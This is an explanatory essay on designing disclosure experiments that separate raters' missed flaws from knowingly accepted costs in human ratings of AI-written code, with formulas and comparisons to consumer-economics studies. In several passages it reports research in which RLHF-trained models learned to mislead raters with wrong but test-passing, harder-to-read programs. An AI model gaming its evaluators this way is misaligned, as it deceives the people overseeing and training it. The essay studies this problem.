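# Telling undetected flaws apart from knowingly discounted costs in human ratings of AI outputs

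## Two reasons a flawed AI output can win a human rating

Companies that build AI systems ask people to rate the systems' outputs and use the ratings to train later versions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a request and one or more outputs, then records a judgement. Sometimes the winning output has a serious flaw. The rater may have missed the flaw, or may have noticed it and preferred the output anyway. The rating is the same in both cases, so finding out which happened takes an experiment.

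### From a rater's choice to a training signal

A rater can score a single output, for instance from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful), or compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Comparison is more common, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Many rating screens offer a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and some early projects used eight steps so that raters could not declare a tie. Those projects, like others since, discarded the degree of preference and used only which output won for training.

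People cannot rate every output that a system produces during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the choices they have collected. It takes a request and an output and returns a single number, $r$. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each output an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring output about a 73% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities.

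Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to assign high probability to the choices that raters made. For each recorded pair, they compute a penalty, $-\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$, and they minimise the average. If the model scores the chosen output one point above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the chosen output one point lower, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is larger. The developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

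The penalty depends on the request, the two outputs and which of them won, but not on the rater's reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model's task as inferring a score from many labels, each of which records only that one answer was preferable to another. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is merely the better of those on the screen, so an answer can win even when both are wrong.

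Labels can also come from other AI models or automatic checks. Outsiders do not know how the leading laboratories combine these with human judgements, though Lambert reports that they still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset.

### A payment function with a copied rule

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a function that handles payments in an online shop. The shop takes 10% off orders of 100 euros or more, and the function has to apply that rule to new orders, invoices, subscription renewals and refunds. The AI system writes the rule out separately for each. Every test passes because the four copies currently match.

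A year later the shop cuts the discount to 5%. A developer changes the rule for orders, invoices and renewals but overlooks the fourth copy, which handles refunds. A customer who paid 190 euros for a 200-euro order and returns it now receives 180. The refund test still checks for the old figure, so it passes too.

On the day of the rating, two raters, Ruth and Daniel, each compare this function with a second one that keeps the rule in one place but is harder to follow from top to bottom. Ruth finds the first function clear, sees that the tests pass and picks it, never noticing that the rule appears four times. Daniel notices the repetition, but he thinks the shop rarely changes its prices and he likes the plain layout, so he picks the same function. Both record "first function better", which adds the same term to the reward model's penalty in each case and pushes up the score of the function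 with the copied rule.

The copied rule is a *latent flaw*, a defect that is present in an output but not obvious when someone rates it. The short refund and the hours spent tracing it are a *deferred cost*, a harm from the flaw that arrives after the rating. For Ruth, the copied rule was an *undetected flaw*, one she did not know of when she chose. If knowing would have changed her choice, her rating is an error called a *failure of observability*. But if someone had pointed out the copies, Ruth might have dismissed them as Daniel did, in which case her ignorance did not affect her rating.

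Daniel knew about the flaw and chose the flawed output anyway, which we call *knowing discounting*. The term applies whether or not he gave the flaw too little weight. Judging that requires a separate benchmark.

### How far real code resembles the example

Coding agents, AI systems that edit software largely on their own, do produce code like this. In one task from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark for how easily people can maintain AI-written code, agents extend a small addition function to new types of number over three steps. Of 23 agent configurations, 17 pasted in a separate definition for every type. Their code still passed all the unit tests, which check the sums but not the structure.

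The later harm from such copies is less settled. For *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2017, first presented in 2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues searched five working software systems for groups of duplicated code and asked the developers about groups whose copies no longer matched. About half of the groups (52%) contained such inconsistencies. Of these, 28% were unintentional, and about half of the unintentional ones contained a fault. The developers confirmed 107 faults in all, including bugs that could crash the program.

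One of the five systems, an old insurance program in Cobol, had far fewer accidental mismatches (10%). Its maintainers said they routinely searched for duplicates. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016), a case study of three Java systems at one company, found that developers changed most of the near-duplicates together. It suggests that their awareness of the copies may explain why the link between copies and faults was weak. So the harm a copied rule does depends partly on whether its maintainers know about the copies.

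Findings on code written by agents conflict. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) examines pairs of successive changes to the same software. In one case, a human's code and an agent's code both pass the first round of tests. An agent then makes a further change to each, and only the version built on the human's code still passes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that when agent code had passed its earlier tests, its quality added no detectable burden to later maintenance. Most of the later burden came from test failures that carried over from one change to the next and that agents almost never repaired.

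Because the payment function passes its tests, the second result gives some reason to doubt that its untidiness will cause problems later. That reason is weak, because the faults Juergens and colleagues found arose the same way as the short refund, from a change made to some copies of the code but not others. Still, an experimenter who wants to study deferred costs has to show that the chosen flaw has one, not only that the code is ugly.

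### Both causes occur, and ordinary data mix them up

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives direct evidence that raters miss flaws. People judged whether a language model's programs were correct, and they erred 31.3% of the time before the model went through RLHF and 45.7% of the time afterwards. Their approval of the programs rose by 14.3%, while actual correctness barely improved. Their task was to judge correctness, not to weigh flaws against benefits, so when they approved a broken program they had missed something. However, these flaws were plain errors without delayed effects, and a flaw that does its damage a year later may be even harder to spot.

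Tiredness is one plausible cause of Ruth's mistake. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI-written code had made reviewing more burdensome. The study links that burden to fatigue, then to shallow or skipped reviews, and then to later problems in the code.

Daniel has real counterparts too. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the future cost of a change that meets an immediate need, and they sometimes admit to it in notes in the code. In *TODO*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) collected 6,540 such notes that mention AI tools and found 81 in which the programmer also admits a shortcoming. One reads "TODO: remove all unnecessary methods; this is an AI-generated file". The programmer knew the file contained unnecessary methods but kept it, at least for the time being.

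Only 22 of the 81 notes describe a definite problem like that in the AI's code. Another 34 express doubt, as when a programmer keeps a function but admits to not knowing what part of it does. Such doubt is not knowledge of a flaw, so a rater who vaguely suspects that something is wrong with the payment function but has not seen the copied rule still belongs with Ruth. The count is also weak evidence of how common knowing acceptance is, because most people who accept a flaw presumably leave no note.

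Data from everyday work rarely show whether people missed a flaw or noticed it and discounted it. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from agents with pull requests from people. In one busy repository, it measured how closely each pull request's most redundant new function resembled existing code. The average similarity was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, so the agents were nearly twice as redundant. Yet across a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, reviewers' comments showed less anger and disgust toward agents' work than toward people's work.

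Huang and colleagues infer that reviewers check whether the code works but not whether it repeats something. That may be right, but a reviewer who saw the repetition and thought it harmless would leave the same polite comment, so the comment's emotional tone doesn't show whether the reviewer noticed the repetition.

Asking raters whether they missed a flaw or knowingly discounted it may produce unreliable answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Someone who doesn't notice that a recorded choice is the opposite of the one they made probably can't give a reliable account of their reasons for choosing.

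Some ratings may have no reason behind them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up a response on the spot without holding a settled view. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their argument applies most to questions of value, and judgements about code could well be steadier. Still, if a rater picks the payment function more or less at random, neither missing the copied rule nor weighing it explains the choice.

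### What "discounting" means here

The word has a broad sense and a narrow one. The economists Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty about whether it will happen. They keep "time preference" for something more specific, the preference for having a benefit now over having it later. In the standard economic model, a cost that lies $k$ years ahead counts for only

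$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^k$$

of its full size, where $\rho$ is the yearly discount rate.

Suppose the repair to the payment function will take ten hours, two years from now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, Daniel should count it as about nine hours today, so the delay alone gives him hardly any reason to ignore it. If he thinks there is a one in ten chance that the pricing rule ever changes, the expected repair time drops to one hour, before any discount for delay. If somebody else will do the repair, he may count it as nothing. All of these are knowing discounting in the broad sense of giving a known cost little weight, for any reason. To show that Daniel gave the repair little weight *because it comes later*, an experimenter would have to change the delay and hold everything else fixed.

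We also can't use a standard discount rate to decide how much weight he should have given it. Frederick and colleagues found that researchers' estimates of discount rates varied enormously, both between and within studies.

Accepting a known flaw can also be sensible. Martin Fowler's *Technical Debt Quadrant* (2009), a short essay by a software engineer, separates whether a team took on a debt deliberately from whether doing so was prudent. A team that knows about a design flaw may reasonably leave it alone in code that people rarely touch, because the flaw will seldom cause problems there. Daniel's reasoning is similar.

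He could also be wrong. Fowler thinks that teams who knowingly go "quick and dirty" are usually reckless, because they underestimate how soon clean code saves more time than it takes to write. Whether this applies to Daniel depends on facts his rating doesn't record, such as how often the shop changes its prices and how long a repair takes. Raters who still prefer the payment function after learning about the copied rule are not necessarily mistaken.

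The basic test is to tell some raters about the copied rule before they choose, a step called *disclosure*. Researchers then compare how often these raters pick the function with how often raters who weren't told pick it. If the informed raters pick it less often, raters need help seeing such flaws. If they pick it just as often, helping raters see such flaws will change little, and researchers should instead examine how much weight the flaw deserves.

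## What a change in preference after disclosure reveals

Comparing informed with uninformed raters shows how many choices disclosure would change, but not how many uninformed raters had already spotted the flaw. Suppose disclosure lowers an output's share of wins by 30 percentage points. Perhaps nobody had spotted the flaw and it puts off 30 in every 100 raters who know about it, or perhaps half had spotted it and it puts off 60 in every 100 who know. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a third group of raters to judge the same output without the flaw.

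### Three groups and one rival

The experimenter prepares three outputs for the same request: the flawed version, a repaired version, and a third output to compare with each of them. If the flawed version is the payment function with its copied rule, the repaired version keeps the rule in one place and changes nothing else. The experimenter randomly assigns each rater to one of three groups, and each rater makes one comparison.

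- One group compares the repaired version with the rival. The share who prefer the repaired version is $R$.
- Another group compares the flawed version with the rival and hears nothing about the flaw. The share who prefer the flawed version is $U$, for "undisclosed".
- The remaining group makes the same comparison after disclosure. The share who still prefer the flawed version is $D$.

An output's win rate depends on what it is compared with, so every rater compares it with the same alternative. Random assignment should make the groups similar in taste and skill. Any difference in win rate too large to be explained by chance then comes from the flaw or the disclosure.

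Now suppose that raters either notice the flaw or don't, with nothing in between. A share $d$ of the undisclosed group notice it unaided. They know what the disclosed group knows, so they choose the output at the rate $D$. The rest see nothing wrong, and for them the flawed version might as well be the repaired one, so they choose it at the rate $R$. Together they give

$$U = d \cdot D + (1-d) \cdot R$$

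which rearranges to

$$d = \frac{R-U}{R-D}$$

The numerator is how much the flaw lowers raters' preference for the output when they have to find the flaw themselves. The denominator is how much it lowers that preference when every rater knows about the flaw. The fraction is the *detection rate*, the share of raters who notice the flaw without help.

### Two sets of results

Say that 80% of raters prefer the repaired version to the rival, 70% prefer the flawed version when nobody mentions the flaw, and 40% prefer it after disclosure. Then

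$$d = \frac{80-70}{80-40} = 25\%$$

so a quarter of raters notice the flaw unaided.

The 70% can also be divided if nobody likes an output more because of its flaw. Disclosure then never leads a rater to switch to the flawed version, so the 40% who choose it after disclosure would also have chosen it without disclosure. Of the 70 percentage points, 40 therefore come from raters who would choose the flawed version even if they knew about the flaw, and 30 come from raters who would choose it only if they didn't know. This calculation needs only $U$ and $D$.

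The detection rate splits the 40 points further. A quarter of the raters who aren't told about the flaw notice it themselves, and 40% of those choose the output anyway, so 10 points come from raters who knowingly discount the flaw. The other 30 points come from raters who miss the flaw but would have chosen the output even if they had noticed it.

Suppose instead that the shares are 80%, 75% and 72%. The detection rate is then 5/8, or 62.5%, and the 75 points divide very differently.

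| | R = 80%, U = 70%, D = 40% | R = 80%, U = 75%, D = 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 25% | 62.5% |
| Noticed the flaw and chose the output anyway | 10 points | 45 points |
| Missed the flaw but would have accepted it | 30 points | 27 points |
| Chose the output only for lack of knowledge | 30 points | 3 points |

When $D$ is 72%, discounting dominates, and telling every rater about the flaw would change only three ratings in a hundred. Discounting would dominate even without the high detection rate. If nobody had noticed the flaw, $U$ would have been 80%, and 72 of those 80 points would still have reflected willingness to accept it. Researchers who want to know how much harm ignorance is doing should therefore look at the gap between $U$ and $D$, because a low detection rate doesn't show that the harm is large.

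The gap also determines what a reward model learns. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output that wins 70% of its comparisons scores 0.85 points above its rival, and one that wins 40% scores 0.41 points below. So if $D$ is 40%, a developer who trains on uninformed ratings rewards an output that informed raters would reject. If $D$ is 72%, the flawed output leads by 1.10 points without disclosure and 0.94 with it, so training favors it either way.

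### What can make the formula wrong

In the derivation, a rater who misses the flaw thinks the output is clean. But people who rate AI-written code may suspect problems they can't see. For example, half of the raters might assume that any code laid out like the payment function repeats its rules. They would then mark down the repaired version as much as the flawed one, and only 40% of them would choose it. Among all raters, $R$ would fall from 80% to 60%, $U$ would fall from 70% to 55%, and $D$ would stay at 40%.

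The formula still gives 25%, which is right for the unsuspecting half. But the output now loses only 15 points after disclosure, down from 30. A researcher could read the small drop as indifference to the flaw, when half of the raters had already counted it against the output. To detect this mistake, the researcher can show a fourth group the repaired version with a true statement that it doesn't have the flaw. If this group chooses it more often than the group that is told nothing, raters had been penalising the repaired version for a flaw it didn't have.

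Raters may also partly notice a flaw. Perhaps nobody finds the copied rule, but the function's length makes everyone a little uneasy, and $U$ drops from 80% to 70%. The formula would then give a detection rate of 25% when the true rate is zero. Research on sales taxes gives some reason to expect such cases. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2016) found that shoppers differ considerably in how much they underreact to a tax missing from the price tag, and that tripling the tax rates nearly doubled shoppers' attention to them. If raters are similar, they will notice a serious flaw more readily than a trivial one of the same kind, so a detection rate measured on one may not apply to the other.

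Another problem is that the raters who notice a flaw may be the ones who mind it most. Suppose a quarter of the raters are careful programmers who always spot the copied rule and strongly dislike it. They choose the repaired version 80% of the time and the flawed one 16% of the time. The others never spot the rule, and disclosure would lower their rate only from 80% to 48%. Then $R$ is 80% and $D$ is 40%, as before, but $U$ is 64%, and the formula gives a detection rate of 40% when the true rate is 25%. The formula measures how much of the total drop in preference after disclosure comes from the raters who had already noticed the flaw. That equals their share of the raters only if both groups react equally strongly.

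In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) study a general form of this problem, in which people's choices vary with seemingly arbitrary features of how the options are presented. Researchers can learn the preferences of people who choose consistently, but to extend the result to everyone, they need to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to presentation. For AI ratings, that means checking whether raters who switch after disclosure differ from those who don't, for example in experience.

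Goldin and Reck also show that weaker assumptions can narrow down the answer without fixing it. The same is true of the 70 points. Some raters may like the copied rule because it lets them read each part of the function on its own. Disclosure could then win over a few raters while driving others away, and these changes would partly cancel out. With $U$ at 70% and $D$ at 40%, at least 10 in 100 raters must choose the output in both conditions, because 70 and 40 add up to 10 more than 100, and at most 40 can. So without the assumption that nobody likes the flaw, the acceptance that survives disclosure is between 10 and 40 points.

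Besides informing raters, a disclosure that singles out one flaw can suggest that the flaw is serious, make them distrust the rest of the code, or lead them to guess what the experimenter wants to hear. Suppose the fact alone would have lowered the output's share to 60%, but the emphasis pushed it down to 40%. The true detection rate would then be 50%, twice what the formula gives, and only 10 points of the output's share would depend on raters' ignorance of the flaw. If raters skim the statement or don't understand it, $D$ stays too high, and the experimenter mistakes their inattention for acceptance of the flaw.

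The formula is also unstable when $R$ and $D$ are close, because it divides by the difference between them. With $R$ = 80%, $U$ = 75% and $D$ = 72%, an error of two points either way in $U$ gives a detection rate anywhere from 37.5% to 87.5%. With $R$ = 80%, $U$ = 70% and $D$ = 40%, the same error gives a range of only 20% to 30%. If $R$ and $D$ are equal, raters give the flaw no weight, and their choices can't show whether they saw it. A result below 0% or above 100% means sampling error is large or one of the assumptions has failed.

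But a failed assumption can also produce a believable figure. For the uneasy raters, the formula gives 25% although nobody found the copied rule. Separately counting how many raters can point to the flaw is a useful check. If 60% can point to it and the formula gives 25%, something in the derivation does not hold for those raters.

### The lightbulb experiments

Economists have faced a similar puzzle about lightbulbs. A compact fluorescent bulb uses about a quarter of the electricity of an incandescent one and lasts about eight times as long, which saves roughly $5 a year. Yet in 2010, Americans had put fluorescent bulbs in only 28% of the home sockets that could take them. Buyers may have overlooked the cost of electricity, or they may have known about it and disliked fluorescent bulbs for other reasons, such as their slow warm-up. The electricity bill comes long after the purchase, much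 as repair work comes long after a rating.

In an earlier study, *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) disclosed a different hidden cost, sales tax. For three weeks, they posted tax-inclusive prices for 750 products in a grocery store. Demand for those products fell by 8%, although the tax itself had not changed.

*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) extended the method by measuring what the same people would pay before and after they received information. Its online experiment drew 1,533 participants from a panel designed to represent the United States. Each had $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents, both of which normally sold for about $4. They chose 15 times at different prices, ranging from a free fluorescent bulb and a $10 incandescent pack to a $10 fluorescent bulb and a free incandescent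 pack. The prices at which someone switched showed how much more that person would pay for one package than for the other.

Participants then read two screens of information and made the 15 choices again. The computer picked one of the 30 choices at random and carried it out. Participants received the bulbs they had chosen and kept what was left of the $10, so a careless answer could cost them money or leave them with bulbs they didn't want.

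The information group learned that eight years of light costs $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, including bulbs and electricity. They read and heard the text, saw the totals in a graph and had to type the difference. Only 64% typed $40 on the first attempt, but 89% had typed it by the end, after seeing a prompt and then the answer itself. The control group read about the number of bulbs in American buildings and sales trends.

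At equal prices, about 77% of the informed participants chose the fluorescent bulb, about 12 percentage points more than in the control group. On average, the information raised what people would pay for it relative to the incandescents by $2.30, which is sizeable compared with a $4 package but small compared with a $40 saving. About 36% of the informed participants raised their valuation by between $1 and $10, while many others did not change theirs.

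In the three-group design's terms, the control group gives $U$ and the informed group gives $D$. At equal prices, about 35% of the control group chose incandescents, compared with 23% of the informed group. If higher running costs don't make anyone like a bulb more, then about 23 of the 35 percentage points reflect acceptance of those costs and 12 depend on ignorance or inattention. Nobody sells an incandescent bulb that runs as cheaply as a fluorescent one, so the experiment has no counterpart to $R$ and can't give a detection rate.

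Allcott and Taubinsky also ran a version in four large home improvement stores. Research assistants asked shoppers a few questions on a tablet, which showed a random half of them the energy costs of the bulbs they planned to buy. All shoppers received a discount coupon, and a random half received an extra 20% off fluorescent bulbs. The extra discount raised the fluorescent share by about 10 points. The information raised it by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 5.8 points with 90% confidence.

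The response to the discount shows that shoppers had not all made up their minds before they came in. Allcott and Taubinsky suggest other reasons for the weak effect. Displays in the aisles already described electricity use, so the control group may have been partly informed, and shoppers distracted by other packages and errands may have paid little attention to the information. Both could happen with AI ratings too. Experienced raters may have learned about a common flaw elsewhere, and a statement that works when a rater sees one comparison on an uncluttered screen may have much less effect in the middle of a long shift.

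### The pure nudge assumption

Economists call an intervention a "nudge" if it changes behaviour without changing prices or removing options. To interpret their $2.30 as the size of buyers' mistakes, Allcott and Taubinsky assume that their information was a *pure nudge*, one that informs everyone who lacked the information, draws their full attention to the cost and has no other effect.

In their model, let $v$ be how much more the fluorescent bulb is truly worth to a buyer than the incandescents, $p$ how much more it costs, and $b$ the amount by which the buyer undervalues it. The buyer chooses the fluorescent bulb if

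$$v - b > p$$

A pure nudge reduces $b$ to zero and leaves $v$ unchanged, so the change it causes in what a person would pay equals that person's mistake. Allcott and Taubinsky call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach and treat it as an approximation.

The experimenters had one group of participants read about the drawbacks of fluorescent bulbs, their mercury content and slow warm-up, as well as the savings. These people had less reason to think that the experimenters wanted them to buy fluorescent bulbs, yet their choices shifted about as much as those of people who read only about the savings. Another group read the information without making the first 15 choices. Their choices matched those of people who had chosen both before and after reading, so a wish to stay consistent with earlier answers did not seem to keep people from changing their choices.

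It is less clear that everyone took in the information. In a survey afterwards, only about 30% of the informed group gave a savings figure that matched what they had read. The information raised these people's valuations 34% more than it raised those of the group as a whole. Anyone running a disclosure test on AI outputs should expect something similar and check what raters understood before concluding that the disclosed group chose knowingly.

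The assumption also builds in a controversial idea about what counts as a mistake. If information removes all of $b$, then whatever people choose afterwards is right for them, and nobody can know about a cost and still give it too little weight. But a researcher has to allow that raters who know about a flaw and accept it may still give it too little weight. Allcott and Taubinsky acknowledge that information would not cure every bias. For instance, people may give too little weight to electricity costs even after seeing the total, because they pay in many small amounts. Raters could make the same mistake about repair work that comes in scattered half-hours.

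Their own data contain a hint of this. An unexpectedly large share of informed participants, about 38%, valued the two packages nearly equally, which would be a strange coincidence if they all fully accounted for a $40 saving. They may have expected to break or throw away the bulb early, in which case their choice was sensible. If they were making a mistake that information didn't correct, the policy conclusion reverses. A ban on incandescents would leave buyers worse off by $0.44 per package under the pure nudge assumption, but better off by $1.22 in a rough calculation that treats the near-equal valuations as mistakes.

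Later experiments give more reason for caution. In *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), participants chose between hypothetical leases on two cars, one of which used more fuel. The researchers used each participant's earlier answers to calculate what the better fuel economy was worth to them, and paid participants more for valuations closer to that figure. This let the researchers measure each participant's mistake without relying on the labels they were testing. Fuel economy labels reduced demand for the less efficient car, but the size of a participant's reaction was unrelated to the size of their mistake.

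In a companion experiment, health labels on sugary drinks had the strongest effect on the least biased people. An intervention can therefore move the average in the expected direction while doing little for the most biased people. The labels were short, and some carried graphic warnings, so a full explanation with a quiz may do better. But a fall from $U$ to $D$ does not by itself show that disclosure corrected the raters who had misjudged the output.

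### Why a change in share does not measure the size of the mistake

The gap between $U$ and $D$ shows how many ratings change, but not how far each rater had misjudged the output. Suppose learning about a flaw lowers every rater's valuation of an output by 2 euros. Most raters will switch if most had valued it 1 euro above the other output, but hardly any will if most had valued it 5 euros above. Every rater had overvalued the output by 2 euros in both cases, so the difference in switching comes only from how close the two valuations were before disclosure.

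Raters' mistakes can also cancel out. If some imagined that a repair would take days and others that it would take a minute, an accurate estimate moves them in opposite directions, so the share can stay the same even though every rater was wrong. Allcott and Taubinsky prove that this can happen with buyers. They calculate that, in conditions like those in the stores, information could raise what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2 on average without changing its market share.

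The size of a mistake can be measured by the price cut that would have had the same effect as the information, but only if everyone on the verge of switching makes the same mistake. The buyers in Allcott and Taubinsky's online data didn't. Information raised the share choosing the fluorescent bulb by 12 points at equal prices and by 7 points when that bulb was $1 cheaper, an average of roughly 9.5. Cutting the bulb's price by $1 raised the share by about 10 points, so by this measure the information was worth about $0.94. But among people whose first choices put them in the same price range, the amount they would pay rose by $2.11, more than twice as much.

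For AI ratings, $D$ at 72% and $U$ at 75% could therefore mean that raters think the flaw is trivial, or that they dislike it a good deal but still choose the output because they like it so much better than the rival. These cases call for different treatment, because a closer rival would reveal the dislike only in the second case. Price measurements could distinguish them without a new rival.

### Adding a price to AI ratings

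In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected more than 25,000 judgements in which labelers picked the better of two AI responses and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The instructions explained that at any higher amount they would rather keep the money. Whitfill and Slocum wanted these amounts because the share of people who prefer a response does not show how much is at stake. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without a spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice.

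The amounts seem meaningful. One labeler would pay 6.34 to replace a response that contained only a spreadsheet error. For a somewhat more formal and informative definition of "nuclear family", the stated amount was 0.13. The labelers said giving prices took only 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. However, there were only five labelers, and they agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small test set.

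To use prices in a disclosure experiment, the researcher can keep the three groups and ask each rater how many euros more the output is worth than the rival. Raters still compare each version with the rival because seeing the flawed and repaired versions side by side would reveal the flaw to uninformed raters. Suppose that, on average, raters value the repaired version at 4 euros more than the rival, the flawed version at 3.25 euros more without disclosure, and the flawed version at 1 euro more with disclosure. Informed raters then count the flaw as a loss of 3 euros. Uninformed raters overvalue the flawed output by 2.25 euros on average, provided that disclosure changes their valuations only by informing them of the flaw.

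Average prices mix in the same way as shares, so the detection formula still applies, and in this example it gives 0.75/3, or 25%. Most raters would choose the flawed output over the rival even after disclosure, and a plain comparison could show almost none of the 3-euro loss.

Once raters know about the flaw, a question about it can no longer reveal it, so the researcher can ask the informed group directly what they would give up for the repaired version. A rater with a 10-euro bonus could choose between the flawed version with the full bonus and the repaired version with 9 euros, then 8, and so on. The list of choices has to run far enough in both directions. In the lightbulb experiment, people who already preferred the fluorescent bulb at every price on the list could not show any increase, and excluding participants at either end of the list raised the estimated effect from $2.30 to more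 than $3.

Whitfill and Slocum did not make their labelers pay the amounts they named, and they defend this by citing earlier findings that hypothetical and real payments do not differ greatly. But someone who has just read about a flaw can name a large sum to look conscientious without having to pay it. Carrying out one randomly chosen decision for real, as Allcott and Taubinsky did, removes that temptation.

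A rater also needs a reason to care which version she gets, since raters normally never see the code again. The experimenter could pay her a fixed fee to come back a week later and change the discount in whichever version she ended up with, so that any extra time spent hunting for copies of the rule would be her own loss. If the copies add 20 minutes on average and she values her time at 15 euros an hour, avoiding them is worth 5 euros to her. An informed rater who would pay only 3 euros is giving the flaw too little weight, unless she has good reason to think she will be faster than average. Repeating the experiment with a longer wait would show whether raters would pay less because the work comes later.

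Some change between two rounds of answers is noise. In the lightbulb control group, whose screens had nothing to do with running costs, roughly one person in ten changed their valuation by more than $2. If raters give prices both before and after disclosure, the researcher needs a control group that answers twice without disclosure, and should subtract that group's average change from the informed group's.

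Time can take the place of money. The experimenter offers the flawed version immediately, or the repaired version after a wait of two minutes, five minutes or longer, and the longest wait that a rater accepts shows how much the repair is worth to them. This may come more naturally to programmers, who often wait for an AI system to finish its work, and it measures the value of the repair in time, the same unit as the repair itself. But the raters have to lose something by waiting. Whitfill and Slocum paid their labelers about $15 an hour, and raters paid by the hour would earn the same while they waited, so the experimenter would have to pay by the task instead.

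## Choosing the flaw and measuring how often raters notice it unaided

Before rating begins, experimenters need a flawed output and a repaired version of it. They also need a direct count of how many raters notice the flaw without help, because a detection rate inferred from win shares can be plausible but wrong.

### Proving that the flaw is there

The best flaws to choose are ones that a test can demonstrate. If a flaw is a matter of taste, a rater who ignores the disclosure may disagree that it is a flaw, rather than knowingly discount its cost. With the payment function, for example, anyone can change the discount everywhere except in the refund code, return an order and see that the refund is too small.

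Without such a test, proving that an output is flawed takes a lot of work. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, guided by the accepted human answers and official documentation, which took about 216 hours. Their agreement was at first only 0.45, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.83 after they repeatedly revised their categories, so one expert's opinion is weak evidence that an output is flawed.

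*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* avoided this labour by using tasks that came with answers. The programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, and three to five people with no time limit had settled the answer to each question about a long passage. But such tests check only the current program, so to prove a deferred cost, the experimenter has to make a later change to the program and test it again.

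### Natural and planted flaws

A flaw can be natural, meaning the AI system produced it, or planted, meaning the experimenter inserted it into a clean output. Planting is convenient because the experimenter knows exactly where the flaw is, can put the same one into twenty outputs, and already has the clean originals to use as repaired versions. It also lets the experimenter vary one thing at a time, such as the number of copies of a rule.

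Planted flaws may be easier to spot than flaws that survive training on human ratings. Such training tends to remove the flaws that raters notice, so those that remain are more likely to be ones raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports a similar pattern. Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, some passed every test raters wrote, and the wrong programs were also more tangled and harder to read. A flaw that an experimenter plants in tidy code has not been through this selection.

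The same researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model that had gone through ordinary RLHF. Human raters detect flaws differently, so this result is only a warning, but they too might notice most planted flaws and still miss those that ordinary RLHF produces.

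A sensible compromise is to remove natural flaws from real outputs. The experimenter searches the outputs for copied rules, confirms each one with a test and repairs it by hand. This takes more work than planting flaws, and it has its own bias, because the experimenter can only use flaws that somebody managed to find, so the ones that are hardest to see will be missing.

### Building the repaired version

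An AI system asked to rewrite an output without the flaw will usually change other things too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) wanted answers that differed in how assertive they sounded, so they gave language models hidden instructions to write either confidently or cautiously. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Among the remaining answers, the cautious ones tended to be shorter, and fewer of them contained factual errors.

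Editing by hand keeps the change small, though even a careful repair can alter how an output looks. If the experimenter moves the discount rule into a function of its own, the payment code loses the plain layout that Daniel liked, and $R$, the repaired version's share of wins, may fall for that reason alone. A better repair leaves the four passages where they are and has each one read the percentage and the 100-euro threshold from a single shared setting. The layout hardly changes, and one edit now updates all four. (The repair covers only changes to those two numbers. If the shop added a second discount tier, someone would still have to edit every passage.)

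Separate raters can then score both versions on qualities that should be equal, such as clarity. Hosking and colleagues ran a similar check, in which a separate group rated only how assertive and how complex the answers were. The ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, but raters also found answers in simpler language less assertive.

The repaired version may also have flaws that nobody has noticed. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which studied AI judges rather than human raters, planted false claims and at first counted a judge's objection as a false alarm if the answer had avoided the planted claim. A human review of 25 such cases found that the judge had caught a different, real error in 22, while two came from labelling mistakes and one was unclear. So when raters object to the repaired payment function, the experimenter should check whether they are right.

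### Recording how bad the flaw is and when it costs something

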